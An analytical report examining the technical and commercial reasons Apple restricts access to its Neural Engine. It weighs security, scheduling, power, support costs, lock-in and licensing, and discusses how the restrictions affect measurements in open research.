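A public intermediate language would restrict Apple's future designs, but probably only slightly. The compiler's lower layers define 88 computing operations, and 83 of them run natively on the M1. The M2 added two and the M3 added three. The M4 raised the maximum matrix dimension from 16,384 to 65,536, and Apple has added more cores, but the list of operations has hardly changed since the M3. Most of these figures come from decompiled software, because Bryngelson measured only the M1 and M5 directly. The compiler also contains operations for 8-bit floating-point numbers that are active only on the newest target. Apple could add such operations to a public language without removing any old ones.

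An intermediate language can't hide every difference between chips. The compiler can resize an image in three ways that round numbers differently, so the same program can give slightly different results on two chips. Apple would have to tell developers which results may vary, as Qualcomm does for Hexagon's matrix unit.

### How stable the private interfaces have been

ANEForge is a rough test of how often Apple changes the software beneath Core ML. The package uses about 30 functions from Apple's private runtime, and Apple has never promised to keep any of them. Bryngelson found that only one of the functions for sending jobs has changed across the releases on which ANEForge has run. macOS 26 introduced a new function for sending a job without waiting for the result, and Apple now discourages using the old one. ANEForge uses whichever is present.

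That is better than Bryngelson's guide suggests, since it warns that the direct route breaks across system updates. But Bryngelson ran the full set of tests on the engine only under macOS 26.5 and 26.6.2, and both releases contained the same version of the engine's compiler. For macOS 14 and 15, automatic tests confirm only that the package loads, because they run on hosted machines that don't expose the engine. The tests therefore provide little evidence of what a major update might do to compiled programs.

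The compiler caused more problems than the functions. Bryngelson wrote a tool that generates random models, runs them on the engine and checks the results against NumPy, a standard numerical library. It found six cases in which Apple's software accepted a model but compiled it incorrectly. Bryngelson also recorded five behaviours that differ between chips or system releases without an error message. One affects convolutions that receive their weights as inputs and process two or more examples at once.

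Apple could reasonably argue that these problems are why it keeps the interface private. If developers relied on the intermediate language, Apple would have to fix incorrect translations promptly and avoid changing results that apps depend on. But Core ML uses the same runtime, so some of the errors could presumably affect ordinary apps. Outside developers would probably find them sooner if Apple published the language. Apple could label the language experimental, as it does with the functions for writing Metal compute kernels, and reserve the right to change it with every release.

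### What the driver checks

Apple has a stronger case for controlling which compiled programs reach the chip. According to *Security and isolation*, the driver verifies the program's signature and the file it came from, then compares the app's identity with that of the program's owner. This last check prevents one app from attaching itself to a model that another app has loaded.

The firmware checks much less. It verifies only that the parts of a program have valid sizes and types and don't overlap, and relies on the driver for the rest. Bryngelson found that on the M1, an unsupported command on the firmware's main channel crashes the firmware. Apple evidently wrote the firmware for input that the driver had already approved, so Apple couldn't safely turn off the signature check without other changes.

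None of this requires Apple to hide the intermediate language. ANEForge already leaves compiling and signing to aned, so Apple could document that route without weakening any of the three checks. Outsiders might then send the compiler more unusual models, and a flaw in the compiler could produce a harmful program with a valid signature. But Core ML already passes models from any app to the same compiler, so Apple has to guard against such flaws anyway.

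### A leak through timing

An app could tell when another app is using the engine, and roughly how much of the time, by timing its own jobs. Bryngelson tested this on an M1. One process repeated a tiny matrix multiplication while a second switched a heavy workload on and off. The multiplication took a median of 152 microseconds when the second process was idle and 355 when it was busy. Over a 10-second run, the timings revealed every switch, with no false alarms.

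Two cooperating apps could also use these delays to pass messages that the system can't see. Bryngelson estimates that they could send roughly 20 to 50 bits a second, based on the shortest bursts of activity that the first process could detect. A test with an actual message sent only 2.5 bits a second, and 14 of the 16 bits arrived correctly.

The leak exposed no data. Bryngelson had three processes run different models at the same time and compare their outputs with known answers. The outputs matched in all 9,000 comparisons, and no process received another's inputs or weights.

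Keeping the stack closed doesn't prevent this leak. An app only has to time its own jobs, which it could presumably do through Core ML too, though perhaps less precisely. Apple could hide the pattern of a sensitive workload by giving apps fixed time slots or by adding dummy jobs.

Accelerators that outsiders can program more freely have much faster leaks. *PAGE404* (2026) describes one on NVIDIA's Grace Hopper, which combines a CPU and a GPU. The leak crosses the partitions that are supposed to isolate customers, and it carried 8,500 bits a second with a 1.5 percent error rate. That is at least 170 times the estimate for the Neural Engine. A second leak revealed how much text a language model had processed, with an average error of 4.6 tokens. Greater access may explain some of the difference in speed, because someone who can write compute kernels can presumably measure small delays more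 precisely. Faster leaks are a drawback of opening a chip, and they matter most in data centres where rival companies share hardware.

### Flaws in the drivers

A flaw in a driver is more serious than a timing leak, because an app that exploits it may be able to take over the whole device. Apple (2023) listed seven flaws under the Neural Engine in its security notes for iOS 17. Five could have let an app run its own code with operating-system kernel privileges, and two could have let it read the kernel's memory. The same notes list three flaws in GPU drivers. Apple's *About the security content of iOS 26.6 and iPadOS 26.6* (2026) listed one Neural Engine flaw, which could have let an app crash the system.

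These counts can't show that the Neural Engine's software is less secure than the GPU's. Apple credits one researcher, Mohamed Ghannam, with reporting five of the seven flaws from 2023, so the total depends heavily on who was looking for them. But an app could have exploited any of the seven, even though Apple offered no direct access to the engine.

Signing didn't keep Qualcomm's Hexagon DSPs safe either, because a signature only shows who approved a program, and an approved program can still be unsafe. In 2021, when Qualcomm still required signatures on all but two chips, Check Point Research reported about 400 unique crashes in dozens of Hexagon libraries. Many of the flaws came from code that Qualcomm's development kit generated automatically. Phones also accepted old signed libraries after Qualcomm had released fixed versions.

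The driver that connects apps to Qualcomm's DSPs has also had serious security flaws. Jenkins (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, describes how crash logs from an attack led to a search that found six flaws in two and a half months. Google's Threat Analysis Group reported that attackers had already used one of them. Hasnain's *The Qualcomm DSP Driver* quotes Project Zero's conclusion that Qualcomm missed the usual 90-day deadline for fixing two of the flaws, and that one was still unfixed after 145 days. Gong's *From Zero To Root*, the abstract of a 2026 conference talk, describes attacking the same driver from an app with no permissions.

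The best evidence for restricting access comes from security flaws in drivers, which are more dangerous when every app can reach the driver. GitHub's *Fall of the machines* reports that Samsung restricted access to its own NPU driver after Project Zero disclosed flaws in it. At the time, any app could still reach Qualcomm's NPU driver on Samsung phones with Qualcomm chips.

But a vendor can limit access to the driver without limiting what developers may compute. If Apple published the intermediate language but still let only the aned daemon open the engine, apps would have no more direct access to the driver than they have now.

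The argument for locking firmware is stronger. Synacktiv's *An Interesting Feature in the Samsung DSP Driver* describes how the DSP in Galaxy S20 and S21 phones could be started with replacement firmware. Combined with flaws in the driver, this could have let an ordinary app gain access to the whole system. Vendors could still let owners unlock their own devices for experiments, as Apple lets Mac owners turn off some protections, as long as apps couldn't do the unlocking.

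### How GPUs run outside programs

Apple and Android phone makers already let outside programs run on the GPU, despite some risk. Hawkes (2020) describes a flaw in a Qualcomm GPU that could have let an Android app escape its sandbox and run code in the operating-system kernel. Vendors fix such flaws rather than close their GPUs, and they rely on memory isolation, in which an address-translation unit limits the memory a program can reach.

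Researchers have studied GPU drivers for longer than NPU drivers. Jenkins (2024) noted that much security research covers Android's GPU drivers, while drivers for other parts of the chip might get less scrutiny. A vendor that suddenly gave every app direct access to an NPU driver could expose many old bugs at once. This risk is a reason to open access gradually, starting with the layers above the driver.

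The Neural Engine has address translation too, but its isolation varies by generation. On the M1, different apps' jobs share some of the translation unit's state. For protected work, the firmware finishes the jobs in progress, powers the engine off and on, and gives one program exclusive use. The M5 has seven separate translation contexts for different clients. It also runs programs inside a secure component that can access only permitted memory. Weak isolation is therefore a plausible reason to refuse outside machine code on the M1 but less convincing on the M5.

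Researchers have built strict isolation for other phone NPUs. *FlexServe* (2026) describes a system that reuses the existing driver inside a sandbox and switches an NPU between an open mode and a protected one. In protected mode, the ordinary operating system can't access the NPU, and address translation restricts the NPU to protected memory. Most apps don't need this much protection from one another.

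### One job at a time

The M1's engine runs one job at a time, so a camera or speech feature that needs it has to wait while another app's job is running. In Bryngelson's timing test, even the smallest competing jobs added about 180 microseconds of delay. Larger models can occupy the engine for much longer, and a long enough job could make a live camera effect skip a frame.

Giving urgent jobs priority solves only part of the problem. Suppose a camera feature needs 5 milliseconds on the engine for every frame, and a new frame arrives every 33 milliseconds. Another app has submitted several jobs of 40 milliseconds each. With priority, the camera's job moves to the front of the queue, but it may still wait almost 40 milliseconds for the current job to finish. If Apple also limited outside jobs to 10 milliseconds, the camera's job would wait no more than 10 milliseconds and finish within 15,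 before the next frame arrives.

Apple already has most of what it needs to run some work ahead of other work. Its driver recognises separate entitlements for real-time priority and for priority levels reserved for the system, according to *Kernel driver and IOKit ABI*. The firmware also keeps a priority queue. Apple could therefore give outsiders more control over what they run and still put its own urgent features first. The firmware's log has an entry for switching between queues, so the engine may be able to interrupt some work, but it isn't clear how quickly.

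A limit on job length should be easier to enforce on the Neural Engine than on a GPU. The Neural Engine runs a fixed graph, which can't contain an endless loop as a GPU compute kernel can, so a program should take about the same time on every run. Apple's software could measure that time once and reject a program that takes too long, or the developer could split the program into shorter ones.

*TZ-LLM* (2025) describes a way for ordinary apps and a protected language model to share a phone's NPU. The ordinary driver keeps a single queue for both kinds of job, and a small protected driver launches the protected model's jobs. The NPU therefore doesn't have to be permanently assigned to software at either privilege level.

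Apps already have to share the engine under Core ML, since any app can submit a large model. More control might attract heavier users, such as people who train models for hours, but Apple could limit their total time as well.

### Power and heat

Outside programs can do little to make the engine draw too much power. Bryngelson found that the M1's engine runs at one fixed clock speed. A hardware regulator estimates power from the chip's activity and slows the work when the estimate exceeds a budget. A continuous convolution drew a steady 1.66 watts for 176 seconds, and the most demanding job reached about 4.7 watts. A badly written program could keep the engine busy and drain the battery, but it couldn't raise the clock speed. The firmware turns on the regulator, so replacement firmware could presumably leave it off, which is a good reason to keep control of the firmware.

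Concern for battery life is a reason to let developers choose the processor. On an M5 Pro, classifying an image with ResNet-18 took an average of 2.34 millijoules on the Neural Engine and 21.8 on the GPU through PyTorch. The GPU's figure varied a lot, and in neighbouring runs it was 5.5 to 12.7 times the engine's. At 30 images a second, the average power is about 0.07 watts on the engine and 0.65 on the GPU. If Apple's software moves such a model to the GPU without telling the developer, the app can use several times as much energy. Developers could prevent this if they were able to require the engine.

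### Documentation and support

Little public evidence shows how much work it would take Apple to document and support direct access. The closest evidence is ANEForge's testing. Before each release, Bryngelson runs 80 small models on the engine, then runs ten of them again with int8 weights. These 90 tests use 67 of the package's 100 main operations. One academic can do this on a couple of Macs. Apple would have to test many more chips and operations, but it presumably does much of this already for Core ML.

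Writing the documentation wouldn't be the main obstacle either. Bryngelson wrote a guide of about 300 pages without Apple's help, and Apple's engineers wouldn't have to reverse engineer their own chip.

Supporting developers afterwards would probably cost more. When his weekend project, *ANE Training*, drew unexpected attention, Singh added a note calling it "a research project, not a production framework". Apple would find it harder to set aside users' expectations. Developers would build products on the new interface, report compiler bugs and complain when an update slowed their models. Tenstorrent supports a much more open stack with far fewer resources, so Apple could afford this, but it would have to take engineers away from other work.

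The amount of work for Apple depends on what it offers. A setting that required models to run on the Neural Engine would need a page of documentation and a clear error message. Some developers would ask why their models failed on older phones, but Apple could leave the setting off by default. An intermediate language would need a full specification and years of maintenance. Promising to support outside compilers on every chip would commit Apple to the most work, and few developers would use that support.

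### How far each reason goes

The table rates how well each reason justifies refusing four kinds of access. "Weak" means a less restrictive measure would deal with most of the problem. "Moderate" means such a measure would help but leave a substantial drawback or risk, and "strong" means refusal is reasonable on most consumer devices. The ratings apply to the Neural Engine and are judgements based on the evidence above.

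| Reason | Requiring the engine (level 3) | Writing programs in an intermediate language (level 4) | Loading code from an outside compiler (level 5) | Replacing the firmware | Less restrictive measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing hardware | None | Weak | Strong for apps, weak for research | Moderate | Translate a documented language on each device |
| Security | None | Weak | Strong on the M1, moderate on the M5 | Strong | Keep aned and the signature check, and isolate each program's memory |
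| Sharing one engine | None | Weak | Moderate | Strong | Combine priorities with limits on job length and total time |
| Power and heat | None; favours access | Weak | Weak | Strong | Keep the hardware regulator on and limit total time |
| Documentation and support | Weak | Moderate | Strong for full support, weak for unsupported access | Strong for full support, weak for unsupported access | Label the interface experimental and limit it to certain chips |

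## The commercial reasons for keeping a stack closed

Commercial motives might explain the restrictions that technical concerns don't justify. These motives are harder to establish because companies seldom say why they keep something closed, so outsiders have to infer them from licence terms, timing and what the vendor's own programs can do.

### Why a dominant vendor might welcome outside software

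Two products are complements if each makes the other more valuable, as chips and software do. *Modularity, Vertical Integration, and Open Access Policies* (Farrell and Weiser, 2002) explains why even a monopolist usually gains nothing by shutting out the makers of complements. In its example, games from competing studios add $100 to what each buyer will pay for a console. If one company controls all the games, they add only $70, and the console maker has to cut its price by $30 or sell fewer consoles. A console maker that took over the games market and earned $20 per customer there would be $10 worse off per customer.

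The same reasoning applies to a company that dominates AI accelerators. Good compute kernels make its chips worth more, whoever writes them, so it can charge more for the chips. It should then close a layer only if that improves the whole product. Farrell and Weiser accept that closing a layer can improve the product. A company that controls both sides of an interface can change them together, whereas a published interface is hard to change quickly.

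They also describe eight situations in which the argument fails. For instance, a complement may turn into a substitute. Netscape's web browser made Windows more useful in the 1990s, but developers could also write programs for the browser itself, and those programs might have made it easier to leave Windows. Microsoft saw the threat and tried to drive the browser out of the market. A portable language such as Triton similarly makes NVIDIA's GPUs more useful but also makes it easier to move to another chip. NVIDIA hasn't blocked Triton, so this is only a possible motive for closing other layers.

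The argument can also fail because of bargaining problems or plain mistakes, so a closed stack may be bad strategy as well as bad engineering. An inventor who needs the vendor's permission may never agree terms with it, or may not bother to start. Managers often dislike helping outsiders compete with their own staff, even when the company would profit. Farrell and Weiser repeat the common criticism that Apple missed its chance in the early 1980s by not licensing its operating system to other computer makers.

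### Where lock-in comes from

A customer's switching costs are what it would have to spend to move to a rival, mostly on rewriting and testing software and retraining staff. If moving would cost a laboratory $2 million, a rival's chips have to be at least $2 million cheaper, or better by the same amount, so the current vendor can charge more.

NVIDIA's customers have high switching costs because they have written so much CUDA code, and they wrote it because NVIDIA documented CUDA well. The lock-in depends on both an open layer, where developers write their programs, and restrictions beneath it that make those programs harder to move to other companies' chips.

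Lock-in explains Apple's policy much less well. A developer who converts a PyTorch model for Core ML has written almost nothing specific to the Neural Engine, and can convert the same model for Qualcomm's Hexagon. If Apple published a programming language for the Neural Engine, developers would write programs that ran only on Apple's chips, and would probably find it harder to switch to another company's.

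### Access without control

A vendor can let outsiders build on its platform without letting them decide how the platform develops. In *Open Platform Strategies and Innovation*, Boudreau (2010) measured the effects of granting access and giving up control separately, using data on 21 handheld computing systems from 1990 to 2004. Some platform owners gave more access than others to companies that wanted to build devices for their operating systems, and some also gave up part of their control over the operating system itself.

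Granting more access made the development of new devices up to five times as fast, depending on how much access the owner gave and how it carried out the policy. Giving up control also sped up development, but the additional effect was about a tenth as large.

If accelerators work the same way, a vendor can get most of the benefit by documenting a language that anyone can use while keeping the compiler to itself. NVIDIA did roughly this with Tile IR. Anyone may reuse it, but only NVIDIA may change the official version. Boudreau's later *Platform Boundary Choices & Governance* found that most successful platform owners in the early mobile industry opened up to outside developers while still coordinating the whole system.

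The evidence from handheld computers may not apply to AI accelerators, because that industry was young and the outsiders made hardware, whereas here they write software. The owners also chose when to open their platforms, and may have done so when they already expected demand to grow. Boudreau's earlier *Does Opening a Platform Stimulate Innovation?* found that innovations affecting the whole system benefited from tight control. One such innovation is the circuit Apple added after the M1 for updating a model's state in place, which needs new hardware, compiler support and a way for apps to use it. A company that controls all three can introduce them together. This is a reason for Apple to keep control of the design, but it could do that and still let outsiders write programs for the chip.

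### When opening pays

A simple rule combines these effects. A vendor should open a layer if

*H* > *S* + *L* + *D*

Here *H* is the profit the company would make on extra hardware sales, and *S* is the cost of documentation and support. *L* is the profit it would lose because customers could leave more easily, and *D* is the profit it would lose because rivals could match features that set its product apart. The table applies the rule to one year at two companies, using invented numbers.

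| | Challenger | Market leader |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators sold now | 100,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Profit on each | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Extra sales from opening | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| *H*, added hardware profit | $20 million | $20 million |
| *S*, support | $8 million | $8 million |
| *L*, if 1 percent of current sales go to rivals | $1 million | $20 million |
| *D*, lost differentiation | $1 million | $5 million |
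| Result of opening | $10 million gain | $13 million loss |

The two companies gain the same number of sales, pay the same for support and lose the same share of their existing business. The leader still loses money, mainly because 1 percent of its sales is 20 times as many accelerators as 1 percent of the other company's. It would profit only if it lost less than 0.35 percent of its sales to rivals. Opening a stack is also hard to reverse, since a company can't withdraw a manual that its rivals have already read. A leader that is unsure of these figures therefore has a reason to wait.

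The commercial case for keeping a stack closed can differ from layer to layer. NVIDIA's decision to open the definition of Tile IR but not the compiler beneath it is consistent with this, though the company hasn't said that this was its reasoning.

For Apple, *H* may be close to zero. Very few people would buy an iPhone because researchers could program its NPU, and most app developers can already use Core ML or the GPU. A modest support cost would therefore be enough reason for Apple to keep the NPU closed, even if it had no plan to lock in customers or hold back rivals. This is probably the simplest explanation for Apple's policy, though Apple hasn't confirmed it. Apple may also care about *D*, because its own AI features compete with other companies' apps.

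### Separating cheap products from expensive ones

Farrell and Weiser's list of exceptions also includes price discrimination, which means charging customers different prices according to what they will pay. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 gamers would each pay $700 for a GPU and 100 data-centre customers would each pay $5,000. At a single price of $700, the vendor takes in $770,000. At $5,000, it sells only to the data centres and takes in $500,000. With a separate product for each group, it takes in $1.2 million, as long as the data centres can't use the $700 one.

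NVIDIA has used its licence to keep its gaming and data-centre cards in separate markets. It changed the terms for its GeForce gaming cards on 30 November 2017, according to *NVIDIA GeForce Datacenter Ban*, a post on the forum of Lambda, which sells GPU computers. The new terms barred customers from using the GeForce driver in data centres. TechRadar's *Here's where Nvidia doesn't want you to run its GeForce GPUs* concluded that NVIDIA wanted to stop companies from choosing these cards over its more expensive Tesla cards for deep learning. NVIDIA said it made the change because it hadn't designed GeForce cards to run around the clock in crowded racks.

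The licence made an exception that counts against that reason: "blockchain processing in a datacenter is permitted". Companies that mine cryptocurrency also run large numbers of cards around the clock, so heat and wear can't fully explain why NVIDIA allowed mining and banned AI. TechRadar's explanation fits the exception better, but it is still an inference. The February 2025 version of the driver licence keeps the ban and no longer mentions blockchain.

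In 2021, NVIDIA used software and firmware for a similar purpose. It roughly halved the speed at which its new GeForce RTX 3060 could mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and introduced a separate line of cards for miners. The driver, firmware and chip checked one another to make the limit hard to remove, but NVIDIA then released a test driver that accidentally removed it. This time the company stated its motive, which was to keep GeForce cards available to gamers.

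A limit of this kind works only if owners can't replace the firmware. Signed firmware therefore helps vendors that want to sell similar chips at different prices, as well as those worried about security.

### Trade secrets, patents and export rules

A vendor may also want to hide its designs. The agreement that covers much of NVIDIA's business software bars customers from using the software to develop competing products and from replacing NVIDIA's components with other software that implements the same functions. The CUDA toolkit and the drivers have separate licences, so these clauses don't directly cover every CUDA user, but they show that NVIDIA is concerned about imitation.

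Secrecy probably hinders small research groups more than large rivals. Bryngelson worked out much of the Neural Engine's design from Apple's software, and a competing chip maker could pay a whole team to do the same. Apple has also disclosed some of the design in patent filings, from which work by Handley, cited by Bryngelson, reconstructs the engine's architecture. A full manual would still save a rival time and reveal details that the patents leave out.

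Patents can also be a reason for secrecy, because a company that publishes how its chip works makes it easier for others to find infringements. NVIDIA's business software agreement bars customers from using the software to identify or support a patent claim against NVIDIA. This suggests that NVIDIA is concerned about such claims, but it doesn't show that NVIDIA closed any particular layer for this reason.

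Sometimes a vendor doesn't own everything in its stack. NVIDIA's driver licence states that the software belongs to "NVIDIA or its licensors" and gives users no rights to other companies' patents. It adds that users may need further licences for parts such as video encoders and decoders. AMD had already developed support for HDMI 2.1, a standard for connecting displays, and wanted to add it to its open Linux driver, but in 2024 the industry group that controls the standard refused to allow an open-source version.

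Third-party licensing is a good reason to keep some code closed, but it probably applies to only a small part of an accelerator stack, since a matrix unit doesn't need, for example, an HDMI licence. A vendor can also replace the licensed parts or publish everything else, and it can usually document its own instruction set without releasing anyone else's code. Apple may use licensed technology in the Neural Engine, but it hasn't given this as a reason for keeping it closed.

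Export rules can justify a lock on particular settings. In 2022, the United States restricted exports to China of AI chips that combined high computing speed with fast connections to other chips. NVIDIA responded with the A800, a version of its A100 with the connection speed cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second, and said that customers couldn't reprogram it to exceed that limit. If owners could remove the limit with new firmware, the chip might no longer comply. The rules give a vendor much less reason to hide its machine instructions or compiler. NVIDIA's driver licence also requires users to obey export law, but that requirement covers where the software goes and who uses it, and would apply to a well-documented chip too.

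### How to tell strategy from engineering

Vendors seldom state their motives, so the best way to tell commercial reasons from engineering ones is to look for facts that would differ between them. If a vendor closed a layer for engineering reasons, its own software should mostly face the same limits as everyone else's. The vendor can also be expected to open the layer once it has solved the problem, and its decision shouldn't depend much on its market share.

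Apple's own software has some privileges, such as the entitlements for loading adapters and sharing loaded models. Apple's store rules also forbid private interfaces, so no other company can sell iPhone apps built on a rival to Core ML that reaches the engine in the same way.

There is weaker evidence that Apple reserved three other features for itself. Since version 8 of Apple's conversion tools, developers have been able to specify attention as a single operation, but Bryngelson found that Apple's compiler still splits it up instead of using its fused attention layer. If Apple's own models go through the same compiler, they don't get the layer either. Apple could have a private way to use it, but Bryngelson's results don't show one. Examining the compiled programs for Apple's own language models would help settle this. Until someone does, the layer is at least as likely to be unfinished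 or abandoned as reserved for Apple's own use.

Other companies' apps can use direct camera input, and Apple's own camera features may well use it too. It lets an app send a video frame to the engine in the camera's own format, without first converting it to fp16 on the CPU. *Entitlement boundary* reports that on the M1 this works through Core ML, which any developer can use, but fails on the direct route. An app on the direct route can still avoid the CPU conversion by sending plain bytes and having the engine turn them into fp16.

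The performance counters are more clearly off limits. They record what the hardware did during each part of a job, which would help a developer see why a model is slow. *Telemetry and hardware counters*, a chapter of Bryngelson's guide, explains that someone with administrator rights can read the engine's clock but not the counter values. *Security and isolation* describes how, on the M5, the secure component that runs the program produces these values, and the system withholds them from any program without an entitlement. Apple presumably uses them to tune its compiler and models, but there is no direct evidence of which Apple programs read them.

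| Feature | Do Apple's own programs use it? | Can outsiders use it? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapters on a shared model | Five system programs have the entitlement | Only through a partial workaround | A real privilege; motive unknown |
| Fused attention layer | Not shown | Yes, through private interfaces | Unfinished work or a reserved feature |
| Direct camera input on the M1 | Probably | Yes, through Core ML | Not a privilege |
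| Performance counters | Probably, within Apple | No | A real restriction, perhaps for security |

Apple may have reasons other than strategy to give its own programs access that outside developers lack. It can update its own programs whenever it changes an interface, so it makes sense to test new features in them first. Detailed counters could also make it easier for one app to spy on another's work, though Apple could avoid that by showing developers only the counters for their own jobs on their own Macs. How long Apple keeps access to itself is therefore better evidence of a strategic motive than whether it does. Apple used Core AI for its own features before outside developers got it in June 2026. If Apple still reserves adapters for its own programs several years from now, early testing will no longer explain it.

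Qualcomm relaxed its approval rule for outside code on chips that could run such code in a sandbox, as one would expect if the rule had mainly been about security. Apple, by contrast, improved the isolation between programs on the M5's engine but hasn't given outsiders more access to it. The M5 has been on sale for only a little over a year, though, and Apple may want one set of rules for all the chips it still supports. Its refusal to let developers require the engine is harder to excuse, because there was never much technical reason for it.

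Market position also matters. AMD and Tenstorrent, which have far smaller market shares than NVIDIA, have opened more of their stacks, and Huawei announced that it would open most of CANN while it was trying to attract developers. Having fewer customers doesn't make a chip easier to document, so this pattern suggests that commercial incentives matter a great deal. NVIDIA did open part of its driver while it was far ahead, but it kept the layers that would help rivals most closed.

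A company's market position may not explain why it opens or closes a product. IBM kept the interfaces of its mainframe computers secret while it dominated that market, then used an open design when it entered the personal computer market after Apple. Farrell and Weiser suggest that IBM chose the open design almost by accident, even though the choice fits a challenger's strategy. In 2024, AMD had strong commercial reasons to win over developers and promised to publish the source code of its scheduling firmware, but it apparently never did. Security, licensed code or a shortage of staff could explain that, and AMD hasn't said which.

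## What restricted access costs open research

A researcher who times a model through Core ML or Core AI gets the output and the running time, but no record of which processor ran the model. A published speed or energy figure for the Neural Engine may therefore describe the CPU, the GPU or some mixture of the three.

### Figures that may belong to another chip

The error can be large. Bryngelson ran one image classifier, ResNet-18, on all three processors of an M5 Pro. Each image took 0.33 milliseconds on the engine, 1.9 on the GPU and 5.9 on the CPU. Anyone who knew these figures would notice if the whole model had moved to the CPU, but a partial move is harder to recognise. If the model started taking 1.1 milliseconds per image after a system update, a researcher couldn't tell from the timing alone whether Apple's software was sending about half of the work to the GPU or the engine's driver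 had become slower.

Researchers can narrow this down on their own Macs with Apple's profiling tool. Bryngelson also found that someone with administrator rights can read how much energy the engine has used and how many bytes it has exchanged with main memory. In *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model*, Simon (2026) measured the power draw of an M3 Max while it ran Apple's own 20-billion-parameter language model. The engine drew 4.2 watts while the model processed a prompt and 3.8 watts while it generated text, and the GPU stayed idle, so the model evidently runs on the engine.

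Such readings cover the whole engine, so they can't show which operations ran there or distinguish one app's activity from another's. They therefore work best when one model runs for a long time on an otherwise idle machine. iPhone owners can't take them at all because they don't have the necessary administrator rights.

An experienced researcher can usually find out where a whole model ran on one Mac. This is harder for readers of the resulting paper, because Apple's software may place the same model differently on another chip or system version, and the published code would not show the difference.

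### Measurements that disagree

Even researchers who bypass Core ML, and so know which chip they are measuring, have reached conflicting conclusions about Apple's Neural Engine. For example, they disagree on whether it calculates faster with int8 numbers than with fp16.

Based on Singh's early benchmarks, Kumaresan wrote that int8 saves memory bandwidth but no computing time on the M4, because the engine converts the numbers to fp16 before multiplying them. Singh's repository, *ANE Training*, later reported 35.1 trillion operations a second with int8 and 18.6 trillion with fp16, on a chain of 128 convolutions. That test used int8 for both the weights and the intermediate results passed between layers. Int8 weights alone may give a much smaller benefit.

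The new measurement shows that int8 can be faster, but not why. Singh argues that int8 halves the data moving through the chip's own memory between steps, but that compilation still converts the weights to fp16. If so, the multipliers may use fp16 in both tests and spend less time waiting for data in the int8 test.

The other possibility is that the multipliers run faster in int8. Bryngelson found signs in Apple's compiler of a mode that produces eight int8 results per cycle instead of four fp16 results, but two chapters of the guide disagree on whether outside developers' programs use it. One reports that int8 convolutions run 1.4 times as fast as fp16 and approach twice the speed at larger sizes. The other reports almost no difference for a typical convolution and concludes that the multiplication stays in fp16. Draw Things got 22 trillion operations a second from int8 matrix multiplication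 through Core ML, slightly above Singh's best fp16 result. This is consistent with a faster int8 mode but doesn't prove that one was in use.

Apple could easily settle whether int8's gain comes from faster arithmetic or only from moving less data, because the performance counters it withholds from outside apps include separate counts of the cycles spent on fp16 and int8 arithmetic. The answer would affect how people design compressed models for phones. If the gain comes only from moving less data, a small model whose data already fits on the chip may gain nothing from int8, and its designer could keep the more precise fp16.

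Sources also disagree about whether the engine can run concatenation, which joins two tables of numbers end to end. Kumaresan tested an M4 Max under macOS 15 and reported that the engine's compiler rejects the operation. But ANEForge lists it as working, and according to Bryngelson's guide, it has run on the engine since the M1.

The two projects used different chips, macOS versions and entry points into Apple's software, which could explain the conflict. The M4's hardware is an unlikely cause, because concatenation works on chips both older and newer than the M4. The entry point can't be the whole explanation, because Singh used concatenation on an M4 through the same private functions as Kumaresan. The macOS version or the exact form of the request might matter. Kumaresan found that the compiler rejects a matrix multiplication unless the program defines certain settings as named constants,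 and a similar undocumented rule for concatenation would look like a ban on the operation.

Kumaresan's compiler rejects any model that contains concatenation, so developers have to split the model into separate programs, each with its own fixed overhead. If the restriction is a mistake, that extra overhead is unnecessary. Other people may also copy the restriction from Kumaresan's list. A page of documentation with one working example would show whether the restriction is necessary.

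Estimates of the engine's on-chip memory differ even more. Kumaresan, again citing Singh's benchmarks, reports that the M4's engine slows by about 30 percent when a job needs more than 32 MB. Bryngelson puts the threshold at about 2 MB on the M1 and 4.72 MB on the M5. These may be different limits, since Bryngelson's applies to the largest single table in an operation and the 32 MB limit applies to all the data in use. The 32 MB might also include a cache that the engine shares with other processors. A researcher who designs a model around the wrong figure could make its tables several times too large.

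Kumaresan learned the chip's rules by trial and error over 161 engineering tasks. Researchers who use NVIDIA's GPUs don't have to work out that way whether the chip can join two tables, because NVIDIA publishes far more about it. They still run their own benchmarks, so documentation wouldn't end every dispute about speed.

### How much energy is at stake

Bryngelson's ResNet-18 test gives some idea of what is lost when a suitable model runs on the wrong processor. The table's last column converts the energy per image into watt-hours per million images.

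| Processor and software | Number format | Time per image | Energy per image | Energy per million images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Engine, ANEForge | fp16 | 0.33 ms | 2.34 mJ | 0.65 Wh |
| GPU, PyTorch | fp16 | 1.92 ms | 21.8 mJ | 6.1 Wh |
| GPU, MLX | fp16 | 1.83 ms | 34.5 mJ | 9.6 Wh |
| CPU, PyTorch | 32-bit | 5.93 ms | 106.3 mJ | 29.5 Wh |

Classifying a million images would use about 1 percent of a 72 watt-hour laptop battery on the engine and about 8 percent on the GPU through PyTorch. A camera feature that examines 30 frames a second processes a million images in a little over nine hours.

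The figures come from Apple's power-reporting tool, which estimates power from a model of the chip, and Bryngelson didn't check them against a separate meter. The engine's total also includes the energy the CPU used to send it jobs. During the test, the engine drew 4.43 watts and the CPU 2.43, so the CPU used about 35 percent of the energy. Putting several images in each job would presumably reduce that share.

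The table measures the advantage of the engine, which is different from the cost of closing it. Core ML may send ResNet-18 to the engine too, and then a developer who uses only Apple's public frameworks gets most of the same saving. If Core ML sends a fraction *f* of the runs to the GPU, the average extra energy per image is about

*f* × (21.8 − 2.34) = 19.5*f* millijoules

If *f* is 0.1, that is 1.95 millijoules, which nearly doubles the energy per image. If *f* is zero, the restriction wastes no energy. Bryngelson's comparison has no Core ML run, so it gives no estimate of *f*, which probably varies a great deal between models. Researchers could estimate it by running a few hundred common models through Core ML and monitoring the engine's power use. They would learn more about the harm from restricted access this way than from another comparison between the engine and the GPU.

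### What open software does with the engine

Draw Things ran the whole Stable Diffusion 1.5 image generator through Core ML before it settled on using Core ML only for matrix multiplication. The earlier approach limited the app to fixed image sizes and needed 3 to 4 GiB of working memory for a network of roughly 600 million weights.

Its engineers rejected the private interface mainly because they found "no workable path" around the fixed weights. Singh's method of packing the weights into the input might have been too slow for image generation, but the engineers had no manual describing the method or its speed.

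The public route eventually worked, so the restrictions mainly delayed Draw Things. The M3 went on sale in late 2023, but the change to Core ML that made the design practical didn't arrive until September 2025. Outside developers couldn't remove the obstacle themselves.

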